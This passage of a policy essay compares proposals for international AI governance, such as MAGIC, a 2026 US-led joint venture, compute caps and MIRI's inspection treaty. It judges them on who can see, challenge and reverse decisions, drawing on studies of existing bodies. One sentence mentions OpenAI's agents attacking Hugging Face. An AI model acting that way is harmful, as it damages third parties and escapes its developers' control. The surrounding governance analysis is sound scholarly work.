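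Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. On those decisions, the other countries would all be in D's position. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which company should build it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

The second condition, that five other founders agree, could become the only check on the United States. If companies bought all the shares on sale and the countries outside the project had no vote, the nine founders' votes could be the only ones counted. The United States would then have 52 out of 67, or 78 per cent, and would reach two thirds without any ally. The plan's summary includes the second condition, but the draft treaty at the end leaves it out.

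The plan also contains restraints that do not depend on votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and using the model would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These measures could give New Zealand more influence than its votes would, though the emergency switches would be poorly suited to routine disputes, such as those over a budget.

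### Why allocation is harder to check than inspection

Allocation decisions are harder to check than inspections. If an inspector reports 900 chips in a hall that holds 1,000, someone else can find the mistake by counting again. But suppose MAGIC's compute bank has room for one more large job. Kenyan researchers want to look for malaria drugs, Australia wants to forecast bushfires, and South Korea wants to test its power grid against cyberattacks. Auditors could confirm that the chips went to the applicant the staff chose, but no measurement would show which applicant deserved them. The staff would face a similar choice the following month, with different applicants. A court could make the staff give the Kenyans a proper hearing, but judges would be reluctant to decide whether malaria research should take priority over bushfire forecasting.

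The stakes would also be higher than in most inspections. A country with privileged access to AGI could become much richer and stronger than its neighbours. Dividing up compute would be the kind of redistribution that Majone reserved for elected majorities. Intelsat could avoid the military side of this problem because its treaty barred military uses of its specialised services and armed forces built their own satellites. Civilian and military uses of AI would be harder to separate, since the same model might be used to design a vaccine and to plan a cyberattack.

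A body that owned an AI project and also regulated its competitors would have a conflict of interest. Under the 2026 plan, members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. If the project refused a request from Canada, the refusal would protect the project's sales and its shareholders' profits. The refusal might also be justified, because the Canadian model might be dangerous, but outsiders could not easily judge this since much of the evidence would be secret. Approvals are not on the plan's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently refuse Canada by itself.

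The Seabed Authority could face the same conflict if its own mining company ever started work. The United States dealt with a similar problem in 1974, when Congress split up an agency that both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Governments could likewise set up a separate regulator to approve training by the joint project and everyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a monitoring agency for MAGIC but do not say whether it would be independent.

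Intelsat was easier for members to accept because they had alternatives. If a member wanted to launch satellites outside the system, Intelsat could only make recommendations. Competition from regional satellites and undersea cables later forced it to cut its prices, and its members privatised it in 2001. An AGI monopoly would be designed to close the kind of exit that Tobin valued. Its supporters see this as the main benefit, because a project without rivals could stop for several months if its tests went badly. They have a good point about safety, but without alternatives for members, the monopoly would need much stronger internal checks than Intelsat did.

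Fixed formulas could remove some of the discretion. The 2026 plan would set aside 10 per cent of the project for well-behaved countries, dividing half of that equally and half by population. India would get nearly 1 per cent of the project and Naoero about 0.03 per cent, and anyone could check the arithmetic. Members could divide computing time in the same way. Somebody would still have to judge which countries had behaved well, and the plan would cut off the others from all trade related to AI.

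### The comparison with private control

Supporters of an international body can reply that a few companies already allocate compute. The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way* reports a speech that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, gave in Geneva on 19 November 2026. He said five technology companies owned more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with "virtually no checks, no balances, no participation, and no accountability". When chips are scarce, such companies choose between training their next model, serving a large customer and renting to a university, and a university they turn down has nobody to appeal to.

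The news report gives no source for the 70 per cent. The figure also measures ownership, and cloud companies rent many of their chips to others, so it probably overstates how much of the world's AI work the five control directly. But it still undermines the common objection that voters could not control an international body, because voters may not control compute now either.

Türk exaggerated when he said there was virtually no accountability. Companies answer to shareholders, courts and regulators, and the European Commission can fine them or order a model off the market. A customer refused by one of the five owners can also try the other four. MAGIC would replace the five with a single owner for the most advanced work. If 70 per cent held by five owners is too concentrated, it makes little sense to put all frontier training under one owner without better controls than today's companies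 face. Türk called for regulation, safeguards and a fair sharing of benefits, all of which governments could pursue without a monopoly.

If the American government were about to build AGI alone, giving even modest powers to eight allies would be an improvement, and MacAskill thinks it would reduce the risk of a dictatorship built on AI. He is less sure that a joint project would be better than well-regulated companies, partly because it would concentrate power. The case for joint ownership is therefore strongest when one government is close to a monopoly, and much weaker while several companies still compete under laws that parliaments can change.

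### The five questions

| Question | Compute cap | MAGIC | 2026 joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the power? | Countries that ratify, starting with two | Countries that join the treaty | Nine founders, then other members |
| Who can see its use? | Governments report chips to international authorities, with no duty to inform the public | Cleared staff, and others only after vetting | The plan requires no public reports |
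| Who can challenge a decision? | Member governments, by negotiation | The plan names nobody | The plan names no court |
| Who can reverse it? | The yearly conference or the future agency, under rules not yet written | The plan does not say | The United States alone, or two thirds for major decisions |
| Who can remove the officials, or withdraw the power? | A country can leave on six months' notice | The plan does not say | The plan has no dismissal procedure, but members must replace the treaty by 2045 at the latest |

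The cap leaves the least to officials' judgment, though it would leave more once the future agency began adjusting the cap and doing its own research. It is also the only one of these proposals that would require governments to protect whistleblowers who reported dangerous projects.

The 1964 Intelsat agreement provided for an impartial tribunal to settle legal disputes between investors, but the proposed joint venture leaves out this protection. A similar tribunal could hear Canada's complaint about a refused training run. It could also hear a case from a country that had lost its good standing, if the treaty let non-members bring cases.

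National parliaments would have their best chance to intervene when the project needed money. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If members paid according to their shares, the United States would owe $520 billion, and Congress could demand answers before approving it. The other founders' parliaments could do the same before approving their smaller contributions. Kenya would receive its shares without paying for them, so its parliament would have no payment to withhold.

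## What the cases share, where they differ, and what a narrower mandate changes

Kenya would hold shares in the joint venture, but its parliament would have little say. Most parliaments are in a similar position with the institutions that already enforce international rules. The table applies the five questions to six existing bodies and six proposals. A challenge counts here only if someone independent hears it.

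| Status | Body | Who authorised it? | Who can see its work? | Who can challenge it? | Who can reverse it? | Who can remove officials or withdraw the power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | Security Council sanctions lists | UN members, then the Council | The public sees names and short reasons | People on one list out of fourteen | The committee or Council, or a court within its own territory | Nobody can remove the permanent members |
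| Existing | International Atomic Energy Agency | Each inspected country | Governments, and the public in part | Governments, in many disputes | A majority of the Board | The Board and General Conference |
| Existing | International Seabed Authority | Members of the convention | The public, except for most expert meetings | Contractors and governments | The Council | The Assembly |
| Existing | European Commission | EU states and lawmakers | The public sees decisions, but little of investigations | Companies and governments | EU courts and lawmakers | The elected Parliament |
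| Existing | OPCW | Members, plus a majority vote in 2018 | The public sees reports on attacks | Nobody, as of right | Two thirds of voting members | The Conference |
| Existing | WTO Appellate Body, before 2019 | WTO members | The public saw rulings | Nobody | All members, or three quarters for later cases | Any one member could block a judge |
| Proposed | MIRI's inspection treaty | Member governments | The United States and China | Nobody | The Technical Body or the Council | The United States and China together |
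| Proposed | ControlAI's licensing plan | National parliaments | Not specified | Companies, in national courts | National regulators and courts, below the ceiling | Members together |
| Proposed | Certification of countries | National parliaments | The public, if the body publishes its audits | Companies, in national courts | National parliaments, at the risk of trade penalties | Each country can leave, at the same risk |
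| Proposed | Compute cap | Ratifying countries | Governments | Nobody | The yearly conference or a future agency | Each country can leave |
| Proposed | MAGIC | Member governments | Cleared staff | Nobody | Not specified | Not specified |
| Proposed | 2026 joint venture | Nine founders, then other members | Not specified | Nobody | The United States, or two thirds on major decisions | Members must replace the treaty by 2045 |

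### Who obtained a review, and how

In four of the six existing bodies, somebody can take a complaint to an independent judge, arbitrator or official. Those who obtained that right usually had something to withhold. Mining companies could refuse to invest in seabed mining, and governments could refuse to sign an inspection agreement. Suspected supporters of al-Qaida had no leverage of their own, but European judges could make banks release the suspects' money. People without such leverage mostly lack the right to complain to someone independent, including those on the Security Council's thirteen other lists and the tuna fisher in Vanuatu.

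The World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, gave outsiders a way to complain after a similar struggle. In the early 1990s, a dam project it was funding on India's Narmada River caused a scandal over the harm to local people and the environment. According to Lall's *Making Global Governance Accountable*, campaign groups in Washington lobbied the Bank's richest members, and the United States, Japan and several Western European countries threatened to cut its funding. The Bank's senior managers resisted, but in 1993 it created an Inspection Panel, to which people harmed by a project can complain directly. Villagers in India gained this right because of pressure from governments they could not vote for.

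Of the twelve bodies in the table, only the European Commission answers to a parliament that voters elect directly. To influence the other eleven, voters have to go through their own government, which helps only if they can remove it and other governments listen to it.

Powerful countries have an advantage that formal voting rules don't show, because institutions need these countries more than the countries need them. The United States has one vote in the OPCW, like every other member, yet it got the director dismissed. It also stopped the Appellate Body's work and is preparing to license seabed mining itself. But American influence has limits. In 2005, the United States objected to a third term for the nuclear agency's director, and too few governments backed it.

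Several of the AI proposals would write this advantage into the treaty, where voters in other countries could at least see it easily. One would create a Council of two governments, and another would set a 52 per cent American share.

The proposals are weakest on the right to challenge decisions. Only the two licensing plans would let a company go to court, and that would be a national court with no power over the international limits. Short policy papers naturally leave out details, but the Security Council ran its sanctions list for a decade before it appointed an Ombudsperson. That delay is a good reason to put a tribunal in the first treaty, because governments that already hold a power have little reason to accept a judge later unless someone can obstruct their use of that power.

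### Evidence from larger samples

Six institutions picked for their enforcement powers cannot establish a general rule, so it helps to compare the pattern with studies of many more.

Lall examined 52 institutions between 1960 and 2018. Each year, he gave each institution up to five points for each of five kinds of control that outsiders can use or observe: public access to documents, evaluation of results, complaints by people harmed, investigation of staff misconduct, and participation in meetings. He also counted the international campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations working in each institution's field. When their number rose by about 50 per cent, the institution's score tended to gain about an extra third of a point a year, which is large because most institutions' scores change little in a typical year.

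Groups based in an institution's five largest member economies accounted for about half of that relationship. This fits the dam case, where the campaigners who mattered most could lobby governments that the Bank could not ignore. Lall also found that pressure on one or two large economies was less effective than pressure on four or more.

An AI institution run by the United States and China would therefore be an awkward case, because campaigners can lobby Congress and sue American agencies, but independent groups in China have far less freedom to press their government. Campaigners' attention also depends on the subject. By 2018 more than 400 international groups worked on economic development and a similar number on public health, but fewer than twenty worked on competition policy. Staff of the IMF, which has no complaints system like the Bank's, told Lall that campaigners gave it less attention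 partly because finance was "drier". Campaigners could easily neglect limits on training compute too.

Lall's results are direct evidence about only some kinds of enforcement. He left out settling disputes and authorising sanctions because few institutions perform these tasks. He also found that campaigning had less effect on bodies that monitor whether governments keep their promises. His explanation is that governments can easily oversee this work, since many such bodies rely on governments' own reports, so governments gain little from extra scrutiny by outsiders. AI inspectors who entered data centres and reran secret calculations would be much harder to oversee, so by Lall's reasoning governments would have more to gain from strong controls on them.

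A second set of studies concerns outside participation. *The opening up of international organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2013) reports that almost every international organisation now involves campaigners, companies or scientists at some level. *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2014) took a random sample of 50 organisations from a list of 182, balanced by region and subject, and measured formal access to 298 councils, committees, secretariats and courts inside them from 1950 to 2010. Access grew quickly after 1990, mostly because existing bodies changed their rules, but 86 bodies were still completely closed in 2010, including the IMF's Executive Board.

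Bodies that monitor and enforce rules were the most open to outsiders, and bodies that take decisions were the least. That openness would not necessarily make an AI inspectorate accountable, despite the apparent conflict with Lall's finding, because outsiders are useful to enforcement bodies mainly for what they know about governments. A human rights group can tell a court about torture that the government concerned would never report. An AI inspectorate could similarly welcome tips about hidden data centres without giving the people who sent them any right to question the inspectors.

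An institution's subject also made a large difference to how open it was. Human rights bodies were the most open, and finance and security bodies were among the most closed. Frontier AI touches on security, so governments would probably want to keep outsiders away. Tallberg and colleagues also counted companies and campaign groups together, so the Seabed Authority counts as more open when it gives a mining company a seat at its meetings.

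Tallberg and his co-authors concluded that democratic members make an institution more open, while Lall found that they had no consistent effect on the controls he measured. Other comparisons have found little connection between the share of democracies in an organisation and how much authority its members give up. A mostly democratic membership probably helps only when somebody inside those democracies pushes for access.

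Institutions also copy one another. *The Spread of Bureaucratic Oversight Mechanisms across Intergovernmental Organizations* (Grigorescu 2010) compared more than 70 organisations and found that this copying helps to explain when they adopt offices to oversee their own staff. An AI institution founded today would therefore probably start with an auditor and an investigator. Copying has spread elections much less, since few organisations outside Europe have followed the EU in letting voters directly elect a parliament.

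### Whether more power means weaker control

*Measuring International Authority* (2017), by the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and their colleagues, scores 76 organisations between 1950 and 2010 on two dimensions of power, delegation and pooling. Delegation is the authority that governments hand to staff, courts and other independent bodies, so voters who dislike it are worried about unelected officials. Pooling is the authority that governments give up to each other when they accept majority votes, and voters who dislike it are worried about foreign governments. MIRI's draft would delegate a great deal of authority to inspectors. The two governments on its Council would pool none with each other, but every other member would give up authority to them.

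In *Polyarchies, Competitive Oligarchies, or Inclusive Hegemonies?*, Belém Lopes (2015) adapted Dahl's tests for national democracies to 23 global organisations. He gave each organisation up to 24 points in total for participation and the ability to oppose those in charge.

| Organisation | Main work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Education and culture | 19 |
| World Health Organization | Public health | 18 |
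| International Seabed Authority | Seabed mining | 17 |
| United Nations | General | 16 |
| World Trade Organization | Trade | 16 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Nuclear inspection | 14 |
| OPCW | Chemical weapons inspection | 12 |
| World Bank's main lending arm | Development loans | 12 |
| International Monetary Fund | Emergency loans | 10 |

The four organisations that lend money or inspect weapons average 12 points, while the other nineteen average a little over 16. On the face of it, governments share less control when more is at stake.

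However, the scores deserve some suspicion. Belém Lopes gives the Seabed Authority full marks for equal voting, although two investor countries can defeat thirty-four opponents on its Council. He gives the nuclear agency no points for letting members oppose the majority, although Russia, China and Niger did so in September 2026. Three quarters of the points concern what governments can do, and the rest outside groups. None measure whether a voter can remove anyone or whether a court can reverse a decision.

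The World Bank's ranking depends on how accountability is measured. It comes near the bottom here because rich members have more votes, yet Lall counts it among the leaders in accountability to outsiders. Both findings can be right, because a borrowing country's government has little say on the Bank's board, while its citizens can complain to the Inspection Panel. Grant and Keohane distinguish these as accountability to those who grant power and accountability to those it affects.

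Thomas Zweifel's 2006 scores suggest no simple link between an institution's power and weak democratic control. He rated eleven institutions on seven democratic criteria, scoring each criterion +1, 0 or −1. The EU came first with +4, and the International Criminal Court, which can send people to prison, came second with +3. The UN, which he judged by its Security Council, came second from last with −5. All three can seriously harm the people they act against. The EU and the criminal court have judges whom no single government can overrule, while the Security Council's permanent members have vetoes.

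These were one scholar's judgments on a crude scale, and Belém Lopes objects that a court, a bank and a regional union are hard to compare. But the ranking agrees with the case studies. An institution can have both strong powers and strong controls when governments design them together, and the best examples depend heavily on courts and, in the EU's case, on democratic members.

### Why public approval is something else

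Surveys suggest that many ordinary people would at least like the chance to run international institutions, although Dahl assumed they had little interest in doing so. In *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations*, Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera (2022) asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between imaginary versions of the UN. They varied the features at random to estimate how much each one attracted people or put them off. Respondents broadly leaned towards versions with more authority and towards versions with directly elected representatives.

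This finding weakens the claim that voters would never accept power above the state. It is weaker evidence about what they would do after such a body closed a local employer, because respondents were choosing between hypothetical institutions and their choices had no consequences. They also compared versions of the UN with each other rather than with their own parliament.

Approval, like trust in the EU, does not make an institution accountable. A town may like a mayor who has cancelled the next election, but it can no longer vote the mayor out. Approval bears on the first of the five questions, because people are easier to govern with a power they would have voted for. The other four are about what people can do after the institution has made a mistake, and a court or an inspectorate can do well or badly on those regardless of its popularity.

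### Which decisions need voters

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, object that writers on AI governance judge it mostly by whether it produces good outcomes. They argue that it also needs at least a minimum of democracy in how people make the decisions. They separate decisions that set the aims and basic rules, in which the people bound by them should have an equal say, from decisions that officials make under a mandate. Experts can make the second kind, provided that democratic bodies gave them the mandate and can take it back, so officials who count chips would not each need to be elected.

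The two also worked on *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023), which asks scholars to judge both the procedure that produces a rule and its effects. A compute limit set by two governments that consulted nobody could still prevent a disaster, while a perfectly democratic assembly could set the limit too high to prevent one.

For the AI proposals, this division is fairly clear at the extremes. An institution can check whether a building holds 900 or 1,000 chips under a mandate. Voters and their representatives should decide how much risk to accept, or whether malaria research should get computing time before bushfire forecasts.

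Some decisions are hard to classify as either technical or political. MIRI's draft treats the training limits as technical definitions, although lowering them far enough would bring home computers under inspection. Testing whether a model is dangerous also combines measurement with a judgment about how much danger is too much. Erman and Furendal's distinction is therefore most useful to the treaty's drafters, who can list in advance the changes that must go back to a parliament.

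### What each way of narrowing would cost

The chemical weapons and trade bodies showed that limiting an institution to one subject does little to keep it accountable if its rules are vague. An AI institution could be narrow in other ways, but each would make it slower or easier to evade.

**Verification without rule-making.** Governments could set the limits themselves and have the institution only report whether everyone had kept to them. Inspectors would have no say over how much compute is allowed. But governments may be slow to lower the limits. If training methods improved threefold each year, as MIRI assumes, a two-year delay would let developers build models that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. Inspectors would also miss dangers the limits don't cover. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, inspectors counting OpenAI's chips would have found nothing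 wrong.

Governments must also stop an accused member from blocking the report. An article in IPS Journal by a former senior official of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, recommends an independent technical body like the one that serves the OECD's convention against bribery. That body assesses each country, and members approve the assessment by consensus minus one, so a country can block a bad report on itself only if another member joins it. In a Council of two, this rule would let either government alone approve a finding against the other, so it makes sense only with a larger membership.

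The main attraction of certifying countries instead of companies is that national parliaments would keep control of the licences. But the institution would have to show that a national regulator had failed, which takes longer than showing that a company broke a rule. A large training run lasts months, so an institution that audited each country every few years could easily arrive after the model was finished. Faster audits would need more staff with more access, which would make the mandate much less narrow.

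**Expiry dates.** If a power lapses after five years, governments must defend it in public to renew it, but developers have a reason to wait for it to lapse. To stop one government from ending the power, as Russia did with the investigation in Syria, members could renew it by majority vote instead of consensus. They could also let inspectors keep counting chips after the deadline, without the authority to stop training runs, so that a failed vote would not end all monitoring.

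The Security Council's sanctions can remain in force after its Ombudsperson's mandate ends. An AI treaty could instead make the inspectors' powers expire with the appeal tribunal's mandate, so that governments would have to keep the tribunal if they wanted to keep those powers. The risk is that a government opposed to the inspectors could try to end their powers by attacking the tribunal.

Requiring parliamentary consent to new limits would do most to keep voters involved, but its effects depend on how many parliaments must agree. Suppose twenty countries belong, and each parliament has a 95 per cent chance of approving a lower limit, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty approve is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If fifteen approvals were enough, the change would almost certainly pass, but up to five countries would have to accept a limit their parliaments had not approved.

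Parliaments could avoid repeated votes by approving a timetable when they ratified the treaty. The training ban might start at 10²⁴ FLOP and fall by a factor of three each year until it reached 10²² FLOP, a little over four years later. Officials would apply the timetable, and lowering the limit below 10²² FLOP would need new votes. But research progress is uneven, and another discovery as important as the transformer would offset almost two years of planned reductions at once. Officials could have an emergency power to lower the limit for six months while parliaments considered the change. Over those six months, methods would on average improve by a factor of about 1.7, which seems tolerable in exchange for a vote.

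Consent also requires a parliament to know whom to question. The IPS Journal article points out that the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors set common standards, works because its members do much the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the ministries that exist cannot investigate or penalise companies. If a foreign ministry sent a diplomat to vote on compute limits, the parliamentary committee that understood chips might have no authority over that diplomat.

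### One institution or many

Governments could also split setting limits, inspecting laboratories and punishing their owners among several bodies, so that no single body could do all three. AI governance is already partly split. Tallberg and colleagues cite a count of 166 AI initiatives by international organisations and 154 by national authorities between 2015 and 2021, with no central institution in charge.

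Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the independent testing that the Finnish and Norwegian Call asked for but has doubts about the new institution it proposes. His model is the internet, where one organisation develops technical standards, regional registries hand out network addresses, and another organisation coordinates names, but none of them runs the whole system.

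Komaitis's best example is internet security. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet, and nobody coordinated the response. Governments, universities and companies then built their own response teams, and in 1990 a forum began to connect them. Komaitis would connect national AI institutes in the same way, and they would test models by common methods and share what they learned. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a failure in a local language that an evaluator in California would miss.

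The network has a democratic advantage because each institute would answer to its own government and parliament. It would also end governments' dependence on AI companies for evidence about those companies. But the response teams of 1990 were helping computer operators who wanted to get rid of the worm, whereas an AI developer may want to hide a result. The institutes could not make a developer give them access unless a government with authority over it ordered it to, and the countries that most need the information may have no such authority.

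In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil also opposes a single broad agency, mainly because governments disagree so much. When the General Assembly took up its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, five countries voted against it and eight abstained, even though it was non-binding. He would leave weapons, surveillance and development to separate UN bodies that already know those fields, and would rely mostly on voluntary rules. That would limit mandate growth, but voluntary rules would do little about a developer that ignored them.

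In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp describe the disadvantages of splitting governance among several institutions. A single institution can have more political weight, and small countries can follow one set of meetings more easily than ten. Separate institutions may contradict one another, and they encourage forum shopping, in which a government or company takes its case to whichever body will give the answer it wants. The Metals Company did something similar when it turned from the Seabed Authority to Washington. But the three also warn that a central institution may be slow and brittle, and that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They favour centralising only a coherent set of issues, and only if the institution is well designed.

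Fragmentation divides power, but it can also make it hard to tell who is responsible. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives the example of cancer-detection systems that were trained on patients in rich countries and misdiagnose people elsewhere. Singapore relies largely on voluntary frameworks, India's guidelines are not binding, and Brazil's AI bill is still before its legislature. When a system built in one country harms a patient in another, the patient may struggle to find out whose rules applied. Oweke wants the UN to coordinate these rules, but that would help the patient only if some authority had to answer her complaint.

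The best way to keep enforcement accountable is probably to give each kind of decision to a different body. Parliaments would approve the limits, a small inspectorate would check compliance with them, and a separate tribunal would hear complaints from governments, companies and researchers. National governments would impose the penalties under their own laws, so their courts could review them. Komaitis's network would fit alongside these bodies, since institutes that could repeat the inspectorate's tests could show when it was wrong.

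Such a system would still be slower than MIRI's Council of two, and it could fail at the last step, as the nuclear agency's finding against Iran did in 2026. If Washington or Beijing declined to penalise one of its own companies, the inspectors could publish the violation but not stop the training run.
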